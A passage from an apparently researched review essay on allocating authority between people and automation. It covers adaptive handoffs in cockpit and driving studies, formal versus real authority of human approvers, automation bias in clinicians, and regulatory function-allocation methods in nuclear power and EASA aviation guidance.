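| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload rating after the session (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

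Comprehension was much better with voluntary handoffs, averaging 0.84 against 0.64 (p < 0.001). Some of this difference may come from the questions, because an aviator who has just flipped a switch to automate a task will more easily remember that it was automated. Still, knowing who has each task matters in its own right. Perception scores, however, were significantly lower with voluntary handoffs.

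The aviators also did far better on the radio task with voluntary handoffs (p < 0.001), and deciding about transfers did not measurably increase their workload.

The evidence on trust is weaker. A combined analysis found more trust with voluntary handoffs (p = 0.002), but questionnaire scores did not differ significantly, and gaze was the only individual measure that did. Aviators spent about half as much time looking at the automated fuel task when handoffs were voluntary (p = 0.049). Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-placed trust, but it could equally be complacency, since the researchers had set the automation to score only about 80% on that task. Alternatively, the aviators may have chosen to automate the fuel task when it needed little watching.

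### Did the transparent display raise workload?

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays as the default in flight, based on a combined analysis of ten workload measures (p = 0.002). But the aviators' workload ratings, heart activity and pupils did not differ significantly between displays. The only individual measures that did were how efficiently aviators handled several tasks at once and how well they responded to the lights. According to the published averages, they did better on both with the transparent display, which is the opposite of what the paper's text concludes.

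The text and table also disagree about projection. According to the text, opaque displays improved it, but the averages in the table are 0.29 for opaque displays and 0.63 for transparent ones, so one of the two must be wrong. Both show somewhat better comprehension with opaque displays, so the extra panel may have hindered comprehension somewhat, but the study is not a sound basis for hiding information from pilots.

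Other research supports showing people more information. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled their experiments in which people chose uninhabited vehicles for missions with advice from a machine. Fuller explanations of the advice made decisions better and faster and lowered perceived workload. These participants judged one recommendation at a time, whereas the aviators had four tasks competing for their attention, so each finding could be right for its own setting. When participants could choose how much explanation to see, they asked for the fuller version on 41% of missions, but having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

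The Army result on handoffs is more convincing than the one on displays, but it comes from a desktop task battery that reproduces the multitasking of a cockpit without the flying, motion or danger, and each condition lasted only ten minutes. The software also had advance information about upcoming events, which no aircraft has. A real system would sometimes misjudge the pilot's workload, and that would probably make forced handoffs look worse.

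However, all the aviators were alert and had slept for seven and a half hours on average. The study therefore did not test tired operators, for whom Harris and colleagues found that human triggering failed. It also did not test people choosing without help, because the machine suggested when to change in the voluntary condition.

### Taking over from a distracted driver, or handing back

The direction of a transfer may matter as much as who starts it. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, had 31 people drive a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h. Six times per drive, a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel, which meant looking away from the road. They drove in three conditions:

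- Manual: the driver always steered.
- Backup: the driver steered, but automation took over after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. It returned control after the driver had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds.
- Forced: the automation steered, but made the driver take over after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds.

The forced condition resembles real products, even though it sounds perverse. Some cars with partial automation hand control back to inattentive drivers to discourage them from relying on the system too much.

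| Median | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, while the driver was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition had the best average because automation steered 76% of the time. Performance was worst when drivers received control while their eyes and one hand were on the CD player. Their largest errors were significantly bigger than in the backup condition, though not reliably bigger than in manual driving.

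The equipment caused part of the damage. The physical steering wheel did not move with the automated steering, so if the wheel was off-centre when the driver regained control, the simulated car's steering jumped to match it. A better design would avoid that jump, but it would still hand control to someone who was not looking.

With backup, drivers looked away from the road more than they did in manual driving. The automation in the simulator never failed, and there was no other traffic. On a real road, drivers who rely on the backup while changing a CD might get into trouble when it fails to detect that they have looked away. Drivers in the forced condition also looked away slightly more than in manual driving, although the threat of getting control back was supposed to keep their eyes on the road.

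The machine triggered every transfer in both automated conditions, so the experiment can't show whether drivers should decide when to transfer control. Three participants said they would rather change control manually, but a driver distracted by a CD player is a poor judge of when to ask for help. The backup condition also shows that an automatic trigger can be popular if it takes work away at the right moment.

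### Proposing a change or acting first

Detecting that an operator is under strain does not establish that transferring authority would help. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, separates several claims that designers tend to treat as one. Sensors may show that an operator's body has changed without showing why. Knowing the cause would not establish that performance is about to suffer, and a good forecast of a decline would not show that intervening would prevent it. Vogl proposes testing each claim separately and limiting the machine's authority to what the evidence supports, with doing nothing as a legitimate option. Nobody has yet shown that a system built this way works better.

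One way to deal with this uncertainty is to ask the operator, who may know why the estimate is high and whether help would be welcome. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on variable autonomy, notes that people need the relevant information in front of them to decide about a change, and that a machine that can start a change needs programmed conditions for doing so. A system in which the machine proposes a change and the person decides needs both the programmed conditions and the information.

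Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, tested a different compromise with a simulated robotic arm. The machine changed the level of automation by default, and operators could override the change if they felt the need and had the time. Unlike a proposal that needs approval, the change went ahead if the operator did nothing.

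This hybrid improved performance and reduced workload in routine scenarios, and operators preferred it to both a fixed allocation and purely adaptive automation. But Li and colleagues found that the benefits came mainly from operators overusing high levels of automation, so a fixed high level might have done as well there. Heavy use could also leave operators unprepared for a failure, so the experiment is weak support for sharing the decision.

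Suppose the only cost of either method is the operator's time. A proposal takes t seconds to read and answer, whatever the answer is. If the machine acts first, the operator loses time only when the change is unwanted, and then needs k seconds to notice and reverse it. If w is the share of changes that are unwanted, the machine should ask first when

wk > t

For example, suppose answering the machine's question takes 3 seconds and reversing an unwanted change takes 20. If 5% of changes are unwanted, reversals take an average of 1 second per change, so the machine should act without asking. If 25% are unwanted, reversals take an average of 5 seconds per change, so the machine should ask first. The two approaches take equal time when 15% of changes are unwanted.

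Lost time is rarely the only harm from an unwanted change, though. The change can be dangerous before anyone reverses it, and the operator may not notice it, as happened to most of the robot operators whose machine took control during a simulated battery failure. If the better comprehension in the Army study came from making the decision, asking also has a benefit that the formula leaves out. These considerations favour asking more often than the formula implies.

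A proposal also needs to come early enough for the operator to notice it and decide, and for the transfer to take place. The steering study by Melman and colleagues shows how little time there can be. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car that could switch between two steering settings, one of which turned the front wheels twice as far for the same movement of the steering wheel. This sensitive setting was better for curves and the other for straight roads. In one condition, the car switched by itself at set places. In another, the driver pressed a button to switch, and an arrow on the dashboard advised doing so at the same places.

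On curves, drivers kept their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched by itself than when an arrow advised them to switch. The arrow appeared 100 metres before the curves began. At the car's fixed speed of 100 km/h, that left 3.6 seconds, and the switch took 3.5 seconds. A driver who waited for the arrow and took one second to respond would enter the first curve with the steering still changing. Drivers could switch before the arrow appeared, so its timing may not explain the whole difference, but the advice came too late to work as well as the automatic switch.

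Earlier advice would have solved that problem, because the curves were on a map. But advice can't come earlier if nobody can foresee the need for it, as when a driver suddenly looks away. In such cases Inagaki's argument about emergencies applies, and the machine has to act or leave the person without help. Many drivers in the steering study still ranked the automatic version low, so designers who choose it for good reasons should expect some resistance.

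Who should decide also depends on whether the task is passing to the machine or to the person. A machine can often take over a task from a busy person without asking first, provided that the change is obvious and easy to reverse. Before handing a task back, it can usually carry on for a few more seconds while it checks that the person is ready, so it should wait for the person to accept and have a safe way to stop if nobody does.

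## Does a person who only approves still hold authority?

When a machine must wait for approval, a person has the final say, at least formally. But if a controller approves forty turns in an hour and refuses none, an observer can't tell from the aircraft's movements whether the controller checked all forty and found them good or stopped checking after the first five.

### Formal and real authority

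*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over some of a company's decisions but often have little control over its directors.

In their economic model, a superior and a subordinate look into a set of possible projects, some of them harmful. Each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because she might pick a harmful project if she chose blindly. He then has real authority over the decision, although she keeps formal authority.

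By this standard, a controller who forms an independent view of one turn in five has real authority over only those turns. Approving the rest unread can still be reasonable. Whether it does harm depends on how often the machine proposes something the controller would have refused after examining it properly.

Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate, because the superior has less time to find things out. This helps in a human organisation, because people try harder to find good projects when their superiors are less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole argue that the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded. A conflict solver runs the same calculation whether or not anyone overrules it, so overloading the controller brings no such benefit.

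### How a better machine can reduce effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to an employer who has to give authority to either a human employee or an AI:

1. The employer decides which of them has authority.
2. The human decides how much effort to put into finding the best option. More effort gives a better chance of success. The AI has a fixed chance, which the human knows.
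3. The side without authority reports what it has found.
4. The side with authority chooses.

The human has more reason to make an effort when holding authority. If the AI has it, the human's work is wasted whenever the AI also finds an answer. But even a human with authority can fall back on the AI, so effort drops as the AI improves. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the human's chance of finding the best option is

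e = b(1 − βE) with authority, and e = b(1 − E) without it

E is the AI's chance, b is what the human gains from getting their preferred option, and β is the share of that gain the human would get from the AI's choice. The figures below are invented. They are based on b = 0.8 and β = 0.9, and on the assumptions that the human has authority and that the employer would be equally happy with either side's choice.

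| AI's chance of finding the best option | Human's chance | Chance that at least one of them finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 44% | 72% |
| 80% | 22% | 84% |

The pair does worse with a mediocre AI than with none. If the AI had authority, the human's chance would be even lower, at 40% and 16% in the last two rows.

Athey and colleagues conclude that the employer should weigh this loss of effort against the risk that the human will choose something the employer doesn't want. Human authority makes sense if the human's aims are close to the employer's and effort matters. AI authority is always better once E reaches the share of the possible benefit that the employer would get from the human's favourite option. (A condition they derive for one type of effort cost has the ratio of the two efforts upside down, but the general result does not depend on it.)

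The model also implies that an employer might deliberately use a less reliable AI than the best available, to keep the human working. Some evidence supports the underlying effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The model also fits the results of SPECTRA V2, where radar controllers voiced less disagreement with the computer when they had no say in its work.

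In the basic model, an AI that has not found the answer makes no recommendation. Real systems often recommend something wrong without warning, so a drop in human effort could do more harm than it does in the model. People who can refuse a recommendation have a reason to check it, but much less reason if the machine is usually right.

### Losing the ability to step in

An approver may also become less able to take over. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation, mostly with student participants. More automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.51), but also with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). It also tended to reduce workload, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

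The pattern was stronger in six experiments where the more automated version moved from analysing the situation to choosing the action. In these experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This matters for approval because the machine has already chosen the action that the person approves. It is plausible that the trouble starts at this boundary between analysis and choice, but the evidence is thin because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown and the researchers looked for the boundary after their main analysis.

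Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested the same contrast with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. For half the students, the computer highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged which would conflict, then resolved those conflicts. For the other half, the computer resolved conflicts itself. In each version, the computer missed 6 of the 30 conflicts.

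Students whose computer normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones it missed (p < 0.01). An airliner at 480 knots covers about 1.6 nautical miles in that time. Other predicted effects were not statistically significant:

- The two groups resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts (p = 0.14).
- Workload was only slightly lower with more automation (p = 0.08).
- So was engagement with the task (p = 0.05, which the researchers treated as a trend).
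- Fatigue did not differ.

The researchers did not measure situation awareness, so the delay may have had another cause. The students with less automation were resolving conflicts throughout and may have been better practiced. Neither group approved proposals. An approver does more than the students whose computer acted alone and less than those who chose for themselves, so an approver's delay might fall between those of the two groups.

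### Judging with AI advice

Experiments with AI advisers come closer to the approver's job. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision with input from the AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

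The result depended on whether people or the AI did the task better. When people were better, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study on which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
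|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a right of refusal is most useful to someone who could have done the job without the machine, and such people become less common as machines improve.

Newer systems show the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some errors are likely. The main finding is more credible because it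 agrees with the earlier analysis, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

Professionals make both kinds of mistake. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The paper adds that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access gained little from the good advice available to them.

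*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the opposite mistake in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

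Physicians who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so this training did not fully protect them from the errors.

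*Augmentation or erosion?* reports both error rates for the same people in an earlier mammography experiment. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This table converts the reported accuracy into errors.

| Radiologists | Wrong after a correct suggestion | Wrong after a wrong suggestion |
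|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 80% |
| Moderately experienced | 19% | 75% |
| Very experienced | 18% | 55% |

The radiologists rejected correct advice a little under a fifth of the time, since anyone who was wrong after a correct suggestion must have rejected it. The right-hand column is an upper limit on how often they accepted wrong advice, since some may have made a different mistake from the one suggested. More experienced radiologists were much more accurate than less experienced ones when the advice was wrong, but barely more accurate when it was correct. However, the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, and people may react differently when errors are rare.

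### Answerable but unable to refuse

Even a careful expert needs time and information to use a right of refusal. David Woods described operators who are responsible for a machine's decisions but are in no position to reject them. Suppose a reviewer receives 120 proposals in an eight-hour shift and needs twelve minutes to check each one properly. The reviewer can check only 40 of them. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, the reviewer is answerable for six errors but will find only two on average by checking 40 at random.

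The reviewer must decide on the other 80 proposals without checking them. Approving one would be a mistake 5% of the time, while refusing one would be a mistake 95% of the time, and somebody would probably ask why the work was late. So the sensible choice is to approve, as it was for Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. When one of the errors does harm, an investigator with a week to study that case may find the mistake obvious.

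A harsher penalty would not give the reviewer more time, and it might lead them to reject good proposals to protect themselves. The reviewer can reject anything, so their authority on paper matches their responsibility, but their real authority does not.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that requiring a person's approval makes them a necessary part of the process but doesn't by itself make them an overseer. An overseer must be prepared and in a position to notice problems and intervene. Baum and Laux compare a required approval (level 5 on the ten-level scale) to a gate and a veto (level 6) to a switch. They argue that a well-prepared person with a veto may provide better protection than someone who approves everything by routine.

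A veto is plausibly safer when the overseer has few cases to watch and enough time to stop them. It is not safer in general, because an inattentive overseer will not stop anything.

### Remedies for routine approval

One remedy is to ask people for their own judgment before showing them the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, but people still change correct answers to wrong ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. After seeing it, they changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38.

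The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so this figure is not the rate at which experts accepted wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar order with samples from the US Military Academy and the general public. People switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates look much better than the mammography results, but the tasks and calculations differ too much to attribute the difference to the order of events.

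Whether the person or the AI judges first may not matter in every task. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first also takes a person as long as doing the work without a machine. Organisations could have people judge first only in important cases and a random sample of the rest.

Another approach is to show people when the machine may be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6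 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial, which tested professionals with a fairly recent model, is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies. But it combined two changes, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings are also machine advice, and they work when the other models detect the error. A physician who has learned to look for a red light may be less careful when three models make the same mistake and the light is green.

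Explanations are less dependable. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations or confidence levels in their 2024 analysis, although explanations were associated with better results in the 2026 analysis. *Trusting the Tool* offers a possible reason for the mixed findings, which is that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch, but can otherwise increase it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

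Both physician trials used planted errors to measure over-reliance, and an organisation could do the same in ordinary work. It would occasionally insert a proposal it knows to be wrong, record whether the reviewer rejects it, and make sure nobody acts on it. The recruiter experiment suggests that people are more careful when they expect mistakes. However, neither physician trial tested whether regular planted errors keep reviewers alert, and reviewers might learn to recognise them.

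A short test would also provide little evidence of a reviewer's reliability. A reviewer who catches all ten planted errors could still be missing up to 26% of such errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% would take about 60 catches in a row.

The remaining remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and have the reviewer check each one thoroughly. In the example, the reviewer can properly check 40 proposals per shift. If the organisation could identify the 40 riskiest, and these contained five of the six errors, the reviewer could catch five instead of two. The machine would act on the other 80 without approval. It already has real authority over those, but responsibility for the results would move from a reviewer who had no time to check them to whoever chose the rule for selecting proposals for review.

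No experiment described here compared many light approvals with a few serious ones, though some results suggest that a few serious ones would work better. Griffiths and colleagues found that when students felt busier than usual, they were less likely to resolve conflicts the computer had missed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make harmful changes of mind more frequent, but it did make the resulting estimates worse. Replacing many light approvals with a few serious ones has an obvious use in coding tools that prompt for approval. The weak point, as with deferral, is choosing which cases to send to the person.

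### Signs of real authority

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers have real authority without asking them. These signs are all observable:

- Reviewers catch most errors that someone else already knows about, whether planted or found later.
- Their refusals usually turn out to be justified.
- They spend longer on difficult or dangerous cases, and the schedule allows it.
- They open the original evidence, such as the scan or the traffic picture, as well as the machine's summary.
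- Refusing takes no more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort.
- When a reviewer refuses, the action stops, and someone is able to do the job another way.

The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who refuses 1% of proposals may be catching every error if the machine is wrong 1% of the time, but is missing at least four errors in five if it is wrong 5% of the time. Setting a target for refusals would make the rate even less useful, since the easiest way to meet the target is to refuse a few proposals at random.

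## How regulated sectors choose a mode of cooperation

An organisation can test its own reviewers and change the arrangement if they miss too many errors. In nuclear power, aviation and medicine, it may also have to convince a regulator, often before the system is in routine use. There are no accident statistics at that point, so much of the evidence is about how the designers chose the mode of cooperation and whether people will be able to use the authority they formally have.

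### The nuclear allocation procedure

The most explicit procedure comes from nuclear power. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control*, wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They rejected the assumption that a machine must be good at whatever people do badly. Both can sort objects by size at low speed, and neither is well suited to weighing many values against one another. Designers should therefore rate the person and the machine separately, which gives a decision matrix:

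| Expected performance | Who gets the function |
|---|---|
| Only the person is acceptable | The person |
| Only the machine is acceptable | The machine |
| Neither is acceptable | Nobody yet: redesign the function, or include it only as a last resort |
| Both are acceptable, the person much better | The person, unless another consideration overrides this |
| Both are acceptable, the machine much better | Ordinarily the machine |
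| Both are acceptable, with little difference | Either, depending on cost, workers' preferences and proven designs |

The matrix has no numbers on its scales. Earlier methods had relied on standard data about human performance, but hardly any existed for mental work such as diagnosing a fault, so Pulliam and colleagues relied on the judgment of a small team of engineers and human factors specialists. The team's chair, normally an engineering psychologist from outside both design teams, decides if a short discussion produces no agreement. Each round involves several hundred decisions, so the team spends only a few minutes on each and expects to revise many of them.

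Consider the function of keeping enough water in a reactor's cooling circuit. With invented answers, the main steps might go like this:

1. *Must a machine do it?* The answer is yes if the conditions would harm people, the task is beyond them, or law or safety policy demands automation. A large break could drain the circuit too fast for a crew to respond, but people can make small adjustments. The team therefore splits the function into emergency injection of water, routine level control, and dealing with a slow leak.
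2. *Can a machine do it?* Emergency injection is technically feasible, so the machine gets it. Otherwise the designers would have to find another engineering solution.
3. *Must a person do it?* A law or labour agreement may require this, or the function may involve basic policy, such as whether the plant runs at all. Suppose neither applies to the two remaining functions.
4. *What does the work involve?* The team breaks each function into activities such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and responding. It then estimates how well a person and a machine would do the critical ones.
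5. *Is one of them clearly better?* An automatic controller can hold the water level steady for months without getting tired, so it gets the routine control.
6. *Should they divide the steps?* For a slow leak, instruments watch for the signs and a computer suggests possible causes, while the crew interprets the evidence and decides what to do.
7. *Will the crew still know enough?* The team looks again at everything it has given to the machine, and may give some of it back.

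Pulliam and colleagues describe a controller that responds to a small leak by drawing water from the reserves. Because the level looks normal, the operators may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. They then order more water from reserves that are already empty. Both the controller and the operators acted sensibly on the information they had.

A display of the reserves would help, but Pulliam and colleagues wanted operators to have to use this information in their work, because people who only monitor learn more slowly and may stop paying attention. They suggested giving operators some tasks that a machine could do equally well, as long as the tasks were not trivial or demeaning, since the crew is already present and paid and the work keeps them informed.

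The team assigns any function still undecided to whichever option is cheaper or more familiar. It then specifies what automated support people need for their functions and what control they keep over the automated ones. Operators usually monitor an automated function from outside the control loop and can override the machine with manual controls.

The team is lenient in this first round and strict in the second, when it checks for each allocation whether people can perform the task, whether the work suits them more generally, whether the costs are acceptable, whether training and staffing are adequate, whether operators will stay informed, and whether the job will be satisfying. An allocation that fails any of these six tests goes back for redesign.

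Joe, O'Hara and colleagues object in *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* (2015) that such methods assess people mostly as individuals, although control rooms are run by crews. Four capable operators may perform badly together if they don't trust one another or if communication breaks down under time pressure. An allocation that depends on good communication could therefore fail in an emergency even if it passed every individual test.

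### Nuclear review today

The 1983 work still has influence. The NRC's current review guidance, from 2012, makes function allocation one of twelve elements of a human factors review. Staff check that the applicant has identified the functions needed for safety and power generation, and has allocated them to use human strengths and avoid human limitations. In the guidance's example, an action needed within seconds of a pump stopping should probably be automatic because operators are unlikely to react in time.

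It lists five kinds of allocation:

- manual control
- fully automatic control
- shared operation, with some parts automatic and others manual
- operation by consent, in which the machine takes over when operators tell it to
- operation by exception, in which the machine runs the function unless predefined circumstances require a person

Control can change hands under the last two, but only when an operator orders it or the plant reaches a condition that the designers chose in advance. Neither uses a computer to estimate how busy the operator is.

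A reviewer would have less guidance for a system that uses adaptive automation. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* (2025), a literature review from the NRC, cites an evaluation of the agency's guidance for such systems. The evaluation found the guidance adequate for reviewing how operators monitor the system and detect its failures, but not for reviewing the conditions that trigger a change or the operators' shifting roles.

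The gap may not have mattered much so far. Huang, She and colleagues (2024) write in *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* that dynamic allocation has not really been put into practice in complex safety-critical systems. Their proposal begins with a static stage that rules out any person or machine that can't do the task, then uses further rules to score the remaining candidates during operation. In their illustrative figures, a person's suitability falls to 30 when workload is high, to 40 when time is marginal, and to 0 when time is inadequate. An applicant would have to justify each of these numbers and show that the system could distinguish marginal from inadequate time during an accident.

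In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms of Autonomy*, an NRC presentation on the same literature, Dickerson makes a similar distinction. Designers can assign a fixed allocation by qualitative judgment, though data make it more accurate, but a dynamic allocation needs at least some quantitative data. Among the 123 sources reviewed, the most common strategy for keeping people involved was to let them decide when to turn on the automation.

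New reactors may perform some safety functions without action by an operator or a computer, for example when water circulates by natural convection. A draft NRC rule of October 2024 would therefore have applicants show which safety functions depend on active equipment, on passive features such as natural circulation, or on the physics of the reactor itself. Passive systems still depend on people, since a maintenance worker can leave a valve closed.

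In its application, the small-reactor designer NuScale (2025) proposes running up to six units from one control room. Operators would not have to do anything for at least 72 hours after an accident that the plant is designed to withstand. NuScale uses the same five kinds of allocation. It automates work that is repetitive or urgent, follows a complex sequence, or needs constant monitoring, and leaves functions that depend on human knowledge and judgment to people.

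For routine tasks, NuScale prefers the software to detect when action is needed and request the operator's approval. For example, if the coolant in one of the six units needs diluting, the software selects that unit, which guards against the operator picking the wrong one. This also makes the operator an approver, with the risks of routine approval described in the previous section. NuScale expects automation to keep operators aware and engaged by reducing their workload, but this expectation needs testing with real crews.

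NRC staff concluded that NuScale's design process gives reasonable assurance that the final control room will comply with the rules, although the human factors design is not yet complete. The staff therefore approved NuScale's method for making design choices before all the results were available. This is reasonable for a design that will keep changing, provided later test results can still lead to a change in allocation.

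Existing plants can't allocate functions from scratch, although much of the guidance assumes a new design. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022) adapted the procedure for a first-of-a-kind digital upgrade of safety equipment at a US plant. Workshop participants went through scenarios, completed standard questionnaires on workload and situation awareness, and discussed each scenario afterwards. The team noted that US plants had few real examples of function allocation to learn from.

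### Measuring the work an allocation creates

A chart of who does what can make a job look easier than it is. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) point out in *Modeling human-automation function allocation* that dividing a task creates extra work because the parties have to coordinate. Many effects of the division appear only in a detailed simulation or in real operations.

Their group at Georgia Tech developed eight measures for finding such problems. Eric Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, applies them to an airliner descending to land:

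| Measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Workload | Too many actions, or too many at once |
| Coherence | Closely related functions split between pilot and machine |
| Responsibility and authority | Functions the machine controls but the pilot answers for |
| Interruptions | Automation that demands attention while the pilot is doing something else |
| Boundary conditions | Situations beyond what the automation can handle |
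| Adaptation | Whether pilots can change how they work to suit the circumstances |
| Stability | How unpredictable the pilot's work becomes |
| Mission performance | Missed altitude or speed restrictions, wasted fuel or time |

A mismatch between responsibility and authority creates monitoring work. Suppose the autopilot controls six functions and the pilot is responsible for all of them. If the pilot checks each one every 30 seconds and a check takes 3 seconds, monitoring takes up 60% of the pilot's time, even though a chart of who controls each function would list only the autopilot. A designer could reduce the monitoring by making the pilot responsible for fewer functions or by making the checks quicker, but telling the pilot to be more vigilant would only increase it.

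The effect of an interruption depends on its timing, which a chart doesn't show either. A request that takes two seconds to answer is harmless during cruise but may interrupt a pilot who is acting on an instruction from air traffic control. The simulation therefore compared four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual, in a normal descent, a late descent, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. It combined these with three styles of pilot behaviour and three limits on how much the pilot could do at once, giving 144 combinations. No regulator could ask human crews to fly all 144 for every design. But because the simulation used software pilots, it is better suited to finding weak allocations early than to showing that one is safe.

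### The European aviation levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems partly by how much authority the user keeps. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) sets out three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: assistance | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
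| 1B: assistance | Supports a decision | Full |
| 2A: human-AI teaming, cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions that the user directs | Full |
| 2B: human-AI teaming, collaboration | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts with safeguards, and people can override it | Limited |
| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

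EASA's distinction between Level 2A (cooperation) and Level 2B (collaboration) roughly matches the one between static and dynamic allocation. In cooperation, the system helps with the user's goal, and the designers fix the division of tasks beforehand. In collaboration, the user and the system share a goal and can change who does what as the situation develops. EASA treats this flexibility as part of what makes collaboration a more demanding form of teaming.

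The levels describe formal authority, which can differ from real authority. A controller who has no time to question a level 1B system has less authority than the table indicates. Similarly, a machine has more authority than its level indicates when a rule requires people to follow its advice, as pilots normally must with collision advisories.

In its guidance, EASA asks applicants for evidence in four areas: analysis of the system's trustworthiness, assurance of the data and learning process, human factors, and measures to limit any remaining risk. The concept paper covers only levels 1 and 2, so a company that wants to remove the human supervisor has much less guidance.

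In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal was generic, and EASA left the rules for particular parts of aviation to a second proposal. Until such rules take effect, the levels are non-binding guidance for applicants.

### The US test for clinical software

In the United States, part of the answer depends on whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a device if it meets four conditions:

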